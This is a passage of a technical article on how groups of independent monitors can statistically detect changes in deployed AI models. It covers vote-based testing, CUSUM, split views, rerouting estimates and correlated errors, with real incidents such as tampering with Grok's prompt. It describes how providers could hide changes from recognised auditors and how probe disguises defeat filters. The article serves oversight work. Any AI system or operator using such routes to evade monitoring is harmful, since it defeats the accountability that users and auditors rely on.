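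Fischer and colleagues asked how far a group could reduce the samples each member needs if members report only votes. In their method, a monitor draws s samples and votes for drift if any two match:

1. The group chooses s so that an unchanged model causes a vote with a small probability δ, which takes about √(2δd) samples.
2. If the model has changed by ε, the probability of a vote rises to at least (1 + ε²/2)δ. For one monitor this difference is almost invisible.
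3. Over K monitors, the expected number of votes rises from Kδ to at least Kδ(1 + ε²/2), while chance variation is about √(Kδ).
4. The rise stands out once Kδ is of the order of 1/ε⁴. Putting that value of δ into the first step gives about √(d/K)/ε² samples per monitor.

Meir, Minzer and Oshman proved in *Can Distributed Uniformity Testing Be Local?* (2019) that no rule for combining one-bit votes needs fewer samples than this, up to a constant factor, as long as the number of monitors is at most of order d. Each monitor therefore needs √K times fewer samples than it would alone, but the group uses √K times as many in total as a single tester would.

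The next table assumes a million equally likely outputs, ε = 0.5 and 25 monitors. Its figures are useful only for comparison with each other, because they leave out constant factors, which can be large, and the proof for Fischer and colleagues' simple voting method requires far more than 25 monitors.

| Method | Samples per monitor | Samples in total | Example: each | Example: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
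| One tester alone | √d/ε² | √d/ε² | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Pooled samples | √d/(Kε²) | √d/ε² | 160 | 4,000 |
| Votes | √(d/K)/ε² | √(dK)/ε² | 800 | 20,000 |

Voting requires more samples than central testing because it misses matches between samples held by different monitors. If 25 monitors hold 160 samples each, about 96% of all pairs are split between two monitors. A central tester can compare these pairs, but monitors that send only votes cannot, so each has to collect enough samples to find matches among its own.

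Meir and colleagues show that if any one monitor can raise the alarm, each monitor needs nearly as many samples as a single tester would, unless the number of monitors is exponential in 1/ε. Under this rule, each monitor must vote for drift very rarely, so its vote carries little information. They also show that for a substantial gain, the number of votes required to raise the alarm must either be at least of the order of 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, or grow with the size of the group. Fischer and colleagues' method uses a higher threshold, of the order of 1/ε⁴, and neither paper settles whether the lower one would be enough.

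In the refusal example, voting required only 1.6 times as many probes as pooling because there were just two outcomes, far fewer than the 25 monitors. When there are many outputs, a group can reduce them to two outcomes. *Uniformity Testing under User-Level Local Privacy* (2025) describes how participants use shared random numbers to sort the d outputs into two groups. A difference of ε spread over all the outputs typically becomes a difference of about ε/√d in how often an output falls in one of the groups. Each participant estimates that frequency from its own samples and can report a single bit.

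This reduces the problem to the refusal example, but with a much smaller drift. The total number of samples needed is then on the order of d/ε², however many monitors take part. This method needs fewer samples than looking for matches does, but only when there are more monitors than possible outputs. *Distributed Simulation and Distributed Inference* (2018) gives a method for monitors that each have one sample and send one bit. It needs on the order of d/ε² monitors, which is four million in the example above. Meir and colleagues note that the task is impossible with one sample each if any single monitor can raise the alarm for the group.

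Longer reports recover the sensitivity a group loses when its monitors only send votes. Vuursteen (2024) shows in *Optimal Private and Communication Constraint Distributed Goodness-of-Fit Testing for Discrete Distributions* that when each member holds very many samples, reports of about one bit per possible output are enough for the group to match a test on pooled data, up to a constant factor. In the refusal example, a count between 0 and 200 fits in eight bits, so there is little reason to send a vote instead unless the monitors want to keep their counts private or limit the influence of corrupted monitors.

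### Accumulating evidence over time

A group that tests in separate rounds discards the evidence from each round that ends without an alarm. The running score described earlier, which multiplies e-values, keeps that evidence but tends to shrink while the model is unchanged. In the running example, after 100 rounds without drift, the score's logarithm would be about 40 below its starting point. If the drift began then, the score would take about 95 more rounds to return to that point.

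*CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, solves this by resetting the score to zero whenever it would go negative. Each new result x contributes its *log-likelihood ratio*,

ℓ = log( g(x) / f(x) ),

where f(x) is the probability of that result under the baseline and g(x) is its probability after the drift. Natural logarithms are used throughout. A refusal contributes log(0.12/0.10) = 0.182, because it is more likely after the drift. Any other answer contributes log(0.88/0.90) = −0.022. If ℓ_t is the sum of these contributions in round t, the CUSUM score W starts at zero and follows the rule

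W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + ℓ_t).

The monitor raises an alarm when its score, W, reaches a threshold h. In a round of 200 probes, 22 or more refusals raise the score and 21 or fewer lower it, though never below 0. Suppose a monitor starts at 0 and records 19, 26, 22 and 31 refusals in four rounds. Its score stays at 0 after the first round, then rises to 0.83, 0.84 and 2.70.

How fast the score rises after the drift depends on the average of ℓ when the results come from the changed model. This average is the *Kullback-Leibler information*, written I:

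I = sum over all results x of g(x) × log( g(x) / f(x) ).

For one probe in the running example, I is 0.12 × 0.182 − 0.88 × 0.022, or about 0.0021. For a round of 200 probes, it is 0.42. Both figures assume that the drift is known in advance. If the refusal rate rose to 11%, the running total of a CUSUM designed for 12% would barely rise on average, and an alarm would depend mostly on chance.

The best possible delay follows from two approximations, the first of which gives the threshold needed to limit false alarms. On an unchanged model, each probe multiplies the likelihood ratio by a factor that averages 0.10 × 1.2 + 0.90 × 0.978 = 1, so these factors are e-values. The chance that their product ever reaches e^h from a given starting point is therefore at most e^(−h). Since the score can start afresh in any round, false alarms are typically on the order of e^h rounds apart. To average γ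 rounds between false alarms, the group needs a threshold h of about log γ.

The second approximation concerns the drift itself. B affected honest monitors add B × I to the combined evidence in an average round, so the evidence reaches the threshold after about

log(γ) / (B × I)

rounds. Lorden proved that no rule can improve on this when γ is very large, and Fellouris, Bayraktar and Lai (2016), in *Efficient Byzantine Sequential Change Detection*, use it as the standard for judging methods that don't know which sensors are affected.

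Because the delay grows with the logarithm of γ, reducing false alarms from one in 1,000 rounds to one in a million only doubles the delay. The delay is inversely proportional to the number of monitors. With γ = 1,000, the formula gives 16 rounds for one monitor, about three for five and two thirds of a round for all 25. In practice, a delay of less than one round means the group usually detects the drift in the first round. This is consistent with a direct calculation, in which a pooled test with a false alarm rate just under one in 1,000 has a power of 92%.

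### First alarm, voting and Sum-CUSUM

If the drift affects every monitor, the group can reach this delay by adding up all the evidence in each round and keeping a single CUSUM. But unaffected monitors lower the total. In the running example, an affected monitor adds 0.42 in an average round and an unaffected one subtracts 0.40, so the total rises only if at least 13 of the 25 monitors are affected. With 12 or fewer, the score keeps returning to zero, and the group could wait almost as long for an alarm as it would with an unchanged model.

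If each monitor keeps its own CUSUM, an unaffected monitor's score stays near zero and cannot cancel the others' evidence. The group can combine the scores in several ways.

The simplest rule is to raise an alarm as soon as one monitor's score reaches the threshold. Fellouris and colleagues show that the delay is then about log(γ)/I for large γ, or 16 rounds in the running example, regardless of how many monitors are affected. Waiting until several monitors have each raised an alarm at some point does not shorten the delay.

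Voting is faster if the group counts only the monitors whose scores are above the threshold at the same time. On an unchanged model, the chance that one score is above h in a given round is at most e^(−h), so the chance that L independent scores are all above h is at most e^(−Lh). The local threshold can therefore fall from log γ to about log(γ)/L, and the delay falls by the same factor. With five votes required, the delay would be about three rounds. If L equals the number of affected monitors, the delay is the shortest possible. If L is larger, the group must wait for a false alarm from an unaffected monitor, which could take a very long time. Fellouris and colleagues report a suggestion to require only half as many votes as the smallest number of monitors expected to be affected, because the large-γ formula ignores the time spent waiting for the slowest voters.

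*Efficient scalable schemes for monitoring a large number of data streams* (Mei, 2010) introduced *Sum-CUSUM*, which raises an alarm when the sum of all the individual scores reaches a threshold. This removes the need to choose L. As γ grows, the delay of Sum-CUSUM approaches log(γ)/(B × I) for every possible set of affected monitors, even though the group does not know which monitors are affected.

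At realistic false alarm rates, the guarantee is less impressive. Each unaffected monitor's score is usually a little above zero, and these small amounts add up over a large group. Xie and Siegmund (2013), in *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection*, simulated 100 sensors with a mean of 5,000 observations between false alarms. The simple formula suggests a threshold of log(5,000), or 8.5, but sum-CUSUM needed 88.5.

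Sum-CUSUM also doesn't use the shared timing of a change, as *Second-Order Asymptotic Optimality in Multisensor Sequential Change Detection* (2014) points out. If a provider changes a model for everyone at once, the evidence from all the affected monitors should start at the same time. But each monitor's CUSUM effectively has its own starting point, so Sum-CUSUM can add together unrelated runs of chance deviations from different weeks.

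Xie and Siegmund's own method considers one common starting point at a time. For each candidate, it calculates every sensor's evidence ℓ since then and converts it to

log(1 − p₀ + p₀ × e^ℓ),

where p₀ is the fraction of sensors that the user expects to be affected. The method adds up the converted values, takes the highest total over all starting points, and compares it with a threshold. With p₀ = 0.1, evidence of 1 counts for only 0.16, while evidence of 5 counts for 2.8 and evidence of 10 for 7.7. Weak evidence, which is mostly noise, almost disappears, and strong evidence keeps most of its value. The version they tested also estimates the size of the change at each sensor, so the user does not have to specify it.

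In the simulations, the readings followed a bell curve and the change raised the average by one standard deviation, which makes I equal to 0.5. The table compares the average delay, in observations, with the value from the simple formula. The "strongest sensor" rule uses only the sensor with the most evidence, much like acting on the first alarm.

| Affected sensors, out of 100 | Simple formula | Strongest sensor | Sum-CUSUM | Xie and Siegmund, p₀ = 0.1 |
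|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.0 | 25.5 | 53.2 | 31.6 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 18.1 | 23.0 | 14.2 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 12.6 | 9.6 | 6.7 |
| 30 | 0.6 | 9.6 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 7.2 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

The formula underestimates the delay in every row, by a factor of four or more once ten sensors are affected. It assumes that false alarms are extremely rare, and it can give delays shorter than a single observation. It is more useful for showing how delay depends on B and I than for predicting a particular group's delay.

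In the simulations, the best rule depends on how many sensors are affected. Watching the strongest sensor is fastest when only one is affected and slowest when ten or more are. Xie and Siegmund's method is always faster than Mei's Sum-CUSUM rule, but the change always reached all the affected sensors at the same moment. They acknowledge that Mei's rule could be useful if the change reaches sensors at different times. This would happen if a provider introduced a new model region by region.

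Their method still requires a value for p₀, but a poor choice need not delay detection much. When 30 of the 100 sensors were affected, using 0.1 instead of the correct 0.3 lengthened the average delay from 3.2 to 3.6 observations. For larger groups, they suggest running two versions side by side, one with a low p₀ and one with a high p₀, and raising an alarm when either reaches its threshold. Each version needs a higher threshold to keep the combined false alarm rate unchanged. With 400 sensors, two of them affected, the pair took an average of 22.9 observations to detect the change, compared with 27.1 for a single version with p₀ = 0.1.

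## What if the change reaches only some of the monitors?

The number of affected monitors, B, depends on how a change spreads among the provider's customers and whether those it reaches include any monitors. If B is zero, no combining rule can detect the change.

A *split view* exists when different monitors encounter different behaviour at the same time. It can result from a fault or from ordinary commercial practice, and a provider could also create one to mislead its auditors.

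### Why users of one model can get different behaviour

A large provider runs many copies of a model, and a fault in some of them harms only the users whose requests reach those copies. Providers also release changes in stages, starting with a small group of customers to limit the damage from any mistake. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that the company runs Claude on three kinds of chips and sells it through its own programming interface (API), Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. A fault can affect only one of these channels.

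A provider may deliberately serve different models to different customers. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a safeguard introduced with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. When automated classifiers detected signs of suspicious cyber activity, OpenAI sent the high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. Customers could regain access to the stronger model by verifying their identity, so two accounts requesting the same model could receive answers from different models. OpenAI recorded the substitution in the request logs, where a monitor could find it.

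Anthropic at first planned to hide a similar restriction in Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. According to the original system card (the model's safety report), quoted in Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026), Anthropic would, without telling the user, reduce Claude's effectiveness on requests about building frontier language models, for example by altering the prompt. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, critics feared that the hidden limits would stop academic researchers from benchmarking the model. Anthropic soon reversed the policy, and the revised *System Card* (2026) describes a fallback to an Opus model instead.

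A reseller may also answer some requests with a cheaper model, the practice API-TAIL was designed to detect. Finally, a provider that recognises its auditors by their accounts, network addresses or typical questions could give them the original model and everyone else the changed one.

### How many monitors it takes to include an affected one

Suppose a change reaches a fraction q of accounts, and each monitor's account has the same independent chance of being one of them. The probability that all K monitors miss the change is (1 − q)^K, so the probability that at least one encounters it is

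1 − (1 − q)^K.

If the change reaches 5% of accounts, a group of 25 monitors has a 72% chance of including at least one affected account. The group would need 59 monitors to raise this chance to 95%. If the change reaches a small fraction q of accounts, the group needs roughly 3/q monitors for a 95% chance.

| Share of accounts affected | Chance that 25 monitors include one | Monitors needed for a 95% chance |
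|---|---|---|
| 30% | 99.99% | 9 |
| 5% | 72% | 59 |
| 1% | 22% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 2,995 |

An affected monitor can still miss the change. Suppose the refusal rate rises from 10% to 20% for 5% of accounts, and any one monitor can raise the group's alarm at 36 refusals out of 200. An affected monitor reaches that count about 79% of the time, so the group's chance of detection is about 63%, instead of the 72% it would be if affected monitors always detected the change. Pooling the counts would be much worse, because one affected monitor raises the expected total only from 500 to 520, and the group's alarm at 551 would then sound about 8% of the time.

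The formula also holds only if the monitors resemble ordinary customers. If a provider recognises all of them and gives them the original model, q is zero for them, whatever it is for the public, and adding more recognisable monitors does not help. If the change depends on the topic, the choice of probes matters more than the number of accounts. For example, one monitor asking about training infrastructure might have encountered the limits Anthropic first planned for Fable 5, which thousands of monitors asking about household chemicals could have missed.

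### When the provider reroutes part of everyone's traffic

A provider can also change 5% of every account's requests instead of all the requests from 5% of accounts. If the altered model refuses half of its requests, the refusal rate over the whole service rises from 10% to 12% in both cases, as in the running example, but the evidence is spread differently across the monitors.

| | 5% of accounts, all their requests | 5% of requests from every account |
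|---|---|---|
| Affected monitors out of 25 | 1.25 on average, and none 28% of the time | Practically always all 25 |
| Expected refusals at an affected monitor, out of 200 | 100 | 24 |
| Power if any monitor can raise the alarm | 73% | 19% |
| Power of pooled counts | 69% | 98.5% |
| Most useful addition | More accounts | More probes |

A customer deciding whether to complain or switch provider may also want to know what share of traffic the provider is rerouting. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) introduces IRIS, a method that estimates this share from text alone. It uses prompts that request random output, such as a digit or a sequence of 16 bits, because language models are poor at generating random sequences and their errors differ from model to model.

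Before testing the endpoint, the monitor collects answers from a trusted copy of the claimed model and from several possible substitutes. It trains a classifier on them to score how untypical an answer is of the claimed model. An answer that scores above a chosen threshold is a *tell*. Let a be the rate of tells from the claimed model and b the rate from the substitute. If the provider reroutes a share ε of requests, the rate of tells from the endpoint is

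f = (1 − ε)a + εb,

and therefore

ε = (f − a) / (b − a).

For example, if the claimed model produces tells 5% of the time, the substitute 65% of the time, and the endpoint 23% of the time, the estimate is 0.18/0.60, or 30%. If the monitor does not know the substitute, it can set b to 1, the highest possible value. This gives a lower bound of 19% in the example.

Zhang and colleagues tested IRIS by mixing real answers from 17 models on OpenRouter in known proportions. The table shows averages over pairs of models, with 80 probes per audit. For the tests with an unknown substitute, they left the substitute out of the classifier's training data.

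| Share actually rerouted | Power, known substitute | Average estimate, known substitute | Power, unknown substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (false alarms) | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| 5% | 11% | 6% | 14% |
| 10% | 30% | 10% | 32% |
| 20% | 67% | 20% | 61% |
| 30% | 85% | 30% | 78% |
| 50% | 96% | 50% | 91% |

The results for known substitutes exclude 54 of the 272 pairs because the two models' answers were too similar. Many of these pairs were close relatives, such as different sizes of Qwen, and a smaller model from the same family is an obvious choice for a provider trying to save money. The median pair had no false alarms, but one pair had a false alarm rate of 56%. Individual estimates can also be inaccurate. When the researchers replaced 30% of GPT-4.1's answers with a small Qwen model's in a live test, IRIS estimated 43%.

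Eighty probes are therefore too few to detect a 5% share reliably, but a group could pool its tells as it pools refusals. At the rates in the example above, 80 probes from one monitor would produce 6.4 tells on average instead of 4, a difference that is hard to distinguish from chance. Across 25 monitors, the expected number would rise from 100 to 160, an increase of more than six standard deviations.

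These calculations assume that the provider routes each request independently. But many systems use *sticky routing*, which keeps sending a user's requests to the same server. Zhang and colleagues simulated this with 30% of requests going to a substitute model. When about 16 requests in a row went to the same model, power fell from 100% to 77%. The average estimate stayed close to 30%, but the 95% confidence interval contained the true share only 35% of the time. A monitor should therefore spread its probes over many sessions. A group does this automatically if its members use separate accounts.

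A dishonest provider could also recognise requests for random strings and answer only those with the genuine model. A simple text classifier trained to find such requests flagged all 13 obvious ones and three of four disguised ones. A filter that looked for bare strings of bits in the output failed whenever the probe asked for the bits inside a line of a device log. Zhang and colleagues conclude that auditors can evade fixed filters by varying the disguise, but that how to catch a provider that can recognise any request for randomness remains an unsolved problem.

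### Anthropic's faults in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's account of its 2025 faults shows how confusing a real split view can be. On 5 August, a routing error began sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. Two more faults followed on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and the other interfered with the selection of the next token. A routine change on 29 August then increased the share of misrouted requests, which in the worst hour, on 31 August, reached the 16% mentioned earlier.

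Users began reporting worse answers in early August, but Anthropic could not easily distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late August. Its evaluations did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the relevant conversations. The symptoms also varied by platform, so the reports did not point to a single cause. The company's status log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that it added another model to the list of those affected on 12 September. The company declared the incident resolved five days later.

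The routing error affected a larger share of users than of requests. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Because routing was sticky, meaning that follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, some of them received poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

Outside monitors' chances of encountering misrouted requests would have depended heavily on the channel they used. If 25 monitors had sent 5,000 independently routed probes through Anthropic's API, about 40 would have gone to the wrong servers at the initial rate and about 800 in the worst hour. On Amazon Bedrock, where misrouting peaked at 0.18% of requests, about nine would have been misrouted at the peak. On Vertex AI, the rate was below 0.0004%, or one request in 250,000, so the monitors would probably have encountered none.

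Even on Anthropic's own API, 40 misrouted probes might have been too few to reveal a change in the refusal rate. If those servers had refused half of the requests instead of a tenth, the group's total would have risen by only 16 refusals, less than one standard deviation. The stray Thai characters would have been easier to detect, because an unchanged model almost never produces them when answering an English question. A group should let any one monitor raise the alarm for a fault like that.

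Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and by running them continuously on the systems that serve customers. A similar problem occurred the following spring, this time in its products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints to three changes:

- From 4 March to 7 April 2026, Claude Code used a lower default level of reasoning effort.
- From 26 March to 10 April, a bug repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour.
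- From 16 to 20 April, a new instruction in the system prompt limited the length of answers, and coding quality fell. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop.

None of these changes affected the API, so monitors using it could have tested the models every hour and correctly reported no drift. A monitor of Claude Code itself would have missed the second change if it started a new session for every probe. Anthropic's own tests and everyday use did not reproduce the problems at first either. An experiment that ran only inside the company made the deleted reasoning harder to reproduce. Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use exactly the same version as the public.

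Outside monitors cannot rely on a provider's status page to find out whether a change reached only some of them. OpenAI's status page gives availability as an average over all customers and models. In the notice *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), OpenAI warns that individual customers' experience may differ.

### Changes to Grok on X

xAI offers its model Grok as a chat assistant and as an account on the social network X that publicly replies to users. xAI now publishes system prompts for both. In May 2025, only the X account malfunctioned. Newsday (2025) reported that it kept posting about "white genocide" in South Africa in its replies.

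According to xAI's statement, reproduced by VentureBeat, someone made an unauthorised change to the prompt of its bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May. The new prompt directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said that whoever made the change had bypassed its review process (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches*, 2025). A monitor that sent its probes to xAI's API would probably have found nothing wrong, because by xAI's account the change was to the bot's prompt and not to the model.

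Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) describes an earlier change of this kind. In February, an employee altered Grok's prompt, and the chatbot briefly censored sources that accused Elon Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. After the May incident, xAI promised a team that would watch around the clock for problems its automated systems missed.

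In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler on X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) traces this to an update xAI made at about 11 p.m. on 7 July to code that ran before requests reached the bot. The company's apology, quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), says the update was independent of the underlying language model and was active for 16 hours. Even a monitor that probed the right channel once a day, at a random time, would have had a one-in-three chance of missing it.

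Comparing the bot with xAI's published prompts would not have been a reliable check. Willison found that part of the prompt text xAI blamed for the July incident was missing from its published prompt history. To catch such changes, a monitor has to test the product people use and keep its own record of the answers.

### Finding a split view without a correct baseline

Monitors can discover a split view by comparing their results with each other, even if their baseline is out of date or wrong. If all of them reach the same model under the same conditions, their refusal counts should differ only by chance, whatever the true refusal rate. Let x be one monitor's count, x̄ the average count, and p = x̄/n the overall refusal rate. A standard measure of the variation between monitors is

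X = sum over all monitors of (x − x̄)² / (n × p × (1 − p)).

When there is no split, X averages K − 1, which is 24 for a group of 25, and it exceeds 43 in about 1% of rounds. If three monitors each record 60 refusals out of 200 and the other 22 each record 20, X is 194. This is enough to conclude that the monitors did not all encounter the same behaviour, even without an expected refusal rate to compare against.

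The comparison cannot detect a change that reaches every monitor. If the refusal rate rises from 10% to 12% for all 25 monitors, X still averages 24, so the group also needs a baseline. The comparison also cannot show which behaviour the provider intended, since the three unusual monitors may have received an authorised update before the others. It is also less sensitive when the change reaches few monitors. If the refusal rate doubles to 20% for one monitor, X exceeds 43 about half the time, whereas a group that knows the 10% baseline and lets any monitor raise the alarm would detect the change about 79% of the time.

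A more sensitive comparison may find splits between most providers. Zhang and colleagues compared providers of the same open models without a trusted reference. Of 15 pairs of providers, 14 gave measurably different answers to requests for random strings, including some pairs that advertised the same numerical precision. The researchers attribute this to differences in precision and in the low-level code that runs the models. A group whose members used different providers would probably find a split view in most rounds, even if no provider had recently changed anything.

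Monitors should compare results from the same provider, product, region and settings, collected at about the same time. If half the monitors test in the morning and the other half in the evening, a change made for everyone at noon will look as if it reached only half of them. When a change does reach only some monitors, these details can help explain why, because the affected monitors may share a region or a product. Anthropic lacked this kind of information in 2025, when it knew that complaints were increasing but had no clear way to connect them to particular changes.

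### Precedents from internet security

Split views have been a problem in internet security for years. A browser identifies a website by its certificate, a file in which a trusted company (a certificate authority) confirms that a cryptographic key belongs to that site. In 2011, intruders at the Dutch authority DigiNotar issued a false certificate for Google's sites, and attackers used it to intercept the traffic of users in Iran. Users elsewhere still saw the genuine certificate.

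Certificate Transparency, which Google engineers developed in response to such risks, makes false certificates easier to find. Authorities submit the certificates they issue to public logs, and major browsers reject a certificate unless it comes with signed promises from log operators to record it. Website owners can then search the logs for certificates they did not request.

A dishonest log could still show the victim a version that contains the false certificate and show the website's owner a version that doesn't. To prevent this, each log regularly signs a hash that summarises all its entries, and browsers and other observers exchange these signed hashes in a process called *gossip*. The log must be able to prove that each later version only adds entries to an earlier one. It cannot do this if it has shown people incompatible versions, so one exchange between people who saw different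 versions is enough to expose it, and the two signed hashes are evidence that anyone can check.

Certificate Transparency is in daily use, but no major browser has widely adopted any of the several gossip protocols that engineers have proposed for it. Chrome instead checks a sample of the certificates its users encounter against Google's record of the logs.

Certificate authorities commonly check a domain from several network locations. Before issuing a certificate, an authority tests whether the applicant controls the domain, for example by asking the applicant to put a particular file on the website and then downloading it. An attacker who diverts internet traffic near the authority can make it download the file from the attacker's server instead. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority, has therefore repeated the test from several locations since 2020, and industry rules made such checks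 mandatory for publicly trusted authorities in 2025. The authority issues the certificate only if the test succeeds from enough locations. If the attacker diverts traffic from every location, all the tests give the same wrong result, just as monitors do when a change reaches all of them.

The analogy between certificates and AI models is limited because a model's outputs are random. A certificate is a fixed file, so a single mismatch is meaningful, and two incompatible signed hashes are proof of misconduct. A model can give two different answers without having been changed, even at a temperature of zero, so monitors can only compare how often different answers occur and accept some false alarms.

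The voting rule used in domain checks does not transfer directly to AI monitors either. Domain checks can tolerate an occasional location with a different result, because the domain should look the same from everywhere and a network fault may explain the difference. In a group of AI monitors, the one with a different result may be the only one the change has reached.

Providers also don't usually sign their models' answers, so a monitor cannot prove to others that a suspicious answer is genuine. Gossip would work better for fixed data, such as the baseline or a provider's signed statement of which version answered each request. Monitors could compare those statements exactly and prove that a provider had contradicted itself. However, a provider that signed the same false version number for everyone would pass this check, so monitors would still need to probe the model.

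## How independent are the monitors in practice?

Pooling the counts of 25 monitors makes a small drift detectable only if the monitors' errors are unrelated. An error that raises all 25 counts looks like drift, and one that lowers them all can hide it. Separate ownership doesn't prevent such errors. A hospital, a regulator and a university can each run a monitor and still copy the same baseline, install the same testing program and buy access from the same reseller.

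### Causes that monitors share

Monitors can share an error through anything they have in common:

- The baseline. If it gives the old refusal rate as 9% when the true rate was 10%, every copy is wrong by the same amount in every round.
- The probes. If none of the shared questions touches the topic on which the model has changed, every monitor misses the change.
- The network route. Monitors that use one reseller all encounter any fault there, and may mistake it for a change by the model's developer.
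- The software. An update to a shared testing program might change the default temperature, or cut off long replies before the refusal appears.
- The judge. Monitors may use an AI model, known as a judge, to decide whether each reply is a refusal. If they all use the same one, its mistakes enter every count.

A small change in the judge could produce or conceal the whole drift in the running example. Suppose the judge labelled every reply correctly when the monitors recorded their baseline, but its maker has since updated it. If the new version labels one in 45 ordinary answers as a refusal, the measured refusal rate rises from 10% to 12% although the monitored model has not changed. The pooled test would then raise a false alarm 98.5% of the time. If the new version instead misses one refusal in six, the measured rate stays at 10% when the real rate rises from 10% to 12%.

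A judge's mistakes do less harm if they stay the same over time, because they then affect the baseline and the new counts alike. To check whether the judge has changed, monitors can store the replies used for the baseline and have the judge label them again in each round.

### The effective number of monitors

The *correlation* r between two monitors' errors is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. Suppose that every pair of monitors has the same correlation. Each of the K(K − 1) ordered pairs then adds a shared term to the total's variance, which for independent counts was Kσ²:

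Kσ² + K(K − 1)rσ² = Kσ² × (1 + (K − 1)r).

Dividing by K² gives the variance of the average count, (σ²/K) × (1 + (K − 1)r). If the errors were independent, an average over K_eff monitors would have a variance of σ²/K_eff. The two are equal when

K_eff = K / (1 + (K − 1)r).

This is the *effective number* of monitors. With K = 25 and r = 0.1, it is 25/3.4, or about 7. As K grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so at this correlation no group can be worth more than 10 independent monitors.

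In the running example, a correlation of 0.1 raises the standard deviation of the pooled count from 21 to 39 refusals. To keep the false alarm rate at 1%, the group has to raise its threshold from 551 refusals to about 591, and its power falls from about 99% to 58%. If it doesn't know about the correlation and leaves the threshold at 551, about one round in ten produces a false alarm.

| Correlation r | Effective number, 25 monitors | Limit for a group of any size | Power of 25 monitors |
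|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | None | 99% |
| 0.01 | 20 | 100 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 11 | 20 | 78% |
| 0.1 | 7 | 10 | 58% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 3.3 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 17% |

Adding monitors helps only up to a point. At a correlation of 0.1, even an unlimited number would detect the drift in only about 73% of rounds.

Even a shared disturbance that typically moves every monitor's measured refusal rate by only about 0.7 percentage points, up in some rounds and down in others, can produce a correlation of 0.1. Sending more probes does not remove this disturbance. If each monitor sent 2,000 probes instead of 200, the standard deviation of the group's average would fall only from 0.78 to 0.68 percentage points, because nearly all the remaining variation would be shared.

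A group can estimate r from past rounds in which it has good reason to think the model was unchanged. If the total varies by about 39 refusals from round to round instead of 21, the errors are correlated, and 20 such rounds would usually be enough to show this. Comparing monitors within a single round would not reveal the correlation, because a shared error moves all their counts together. Neither check would detect a mistake that stays the same in every round, such as a wrong figure in the baseline.

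### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Software engineers faced the same question when they proposed *N-version programming*. In this method, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the output that most of them agree on. If the versions fail independently and rarely, a majority should almost never fail at the same time.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each version had passed 200 random tests,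 Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a reference program.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight programs failed together.

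The common faults appeared in programs from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the task required. Others forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which they had revised after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities in it. One explanation they offer is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

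Voting still helped, but far less than the theory predicted. In groups of three, the average failure rate was 0.004%, whereas it would have been about 0.0001% if failures had been independent.

The result started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the method's originators, and three of his former students argued that the programmers had followed no proper development process and had tested too little. They also pointed to a UCLA study of six programs, which found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA researchers had counted faults without testing whether the programs failed on the same inputs, which can happen even when the faults are different. They also cited a NASA experiment that rejected independence. It used 20 programs from four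 universities and a development method close to UCLA's, and one of the critics had taken part in it. This account comes from one side of the dispute, but the NASA result is a strong answer to the objection about method.

Another objection was that simultaneous failures matter only if the programs produce the same wrong output, because otherwise the voter can detect the disagreement. This objection has little force for monitors, because a verdict has only two possible values, so any two monitors that miss the same drift give the same wrong verdict.

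Knight and Leveson rejected independence for only one problem. They warned that a group's reliability may be lower than the theory predicts, but they did not claim that voting is useless. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, go further, arguing that experiments cannot establish independence when failures must be extremely rare. A group of monitors meant to raise only one false alarm in a million rounds has the same difficulty, because it will never observe enough rounds to check.

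### Shared errors among language models

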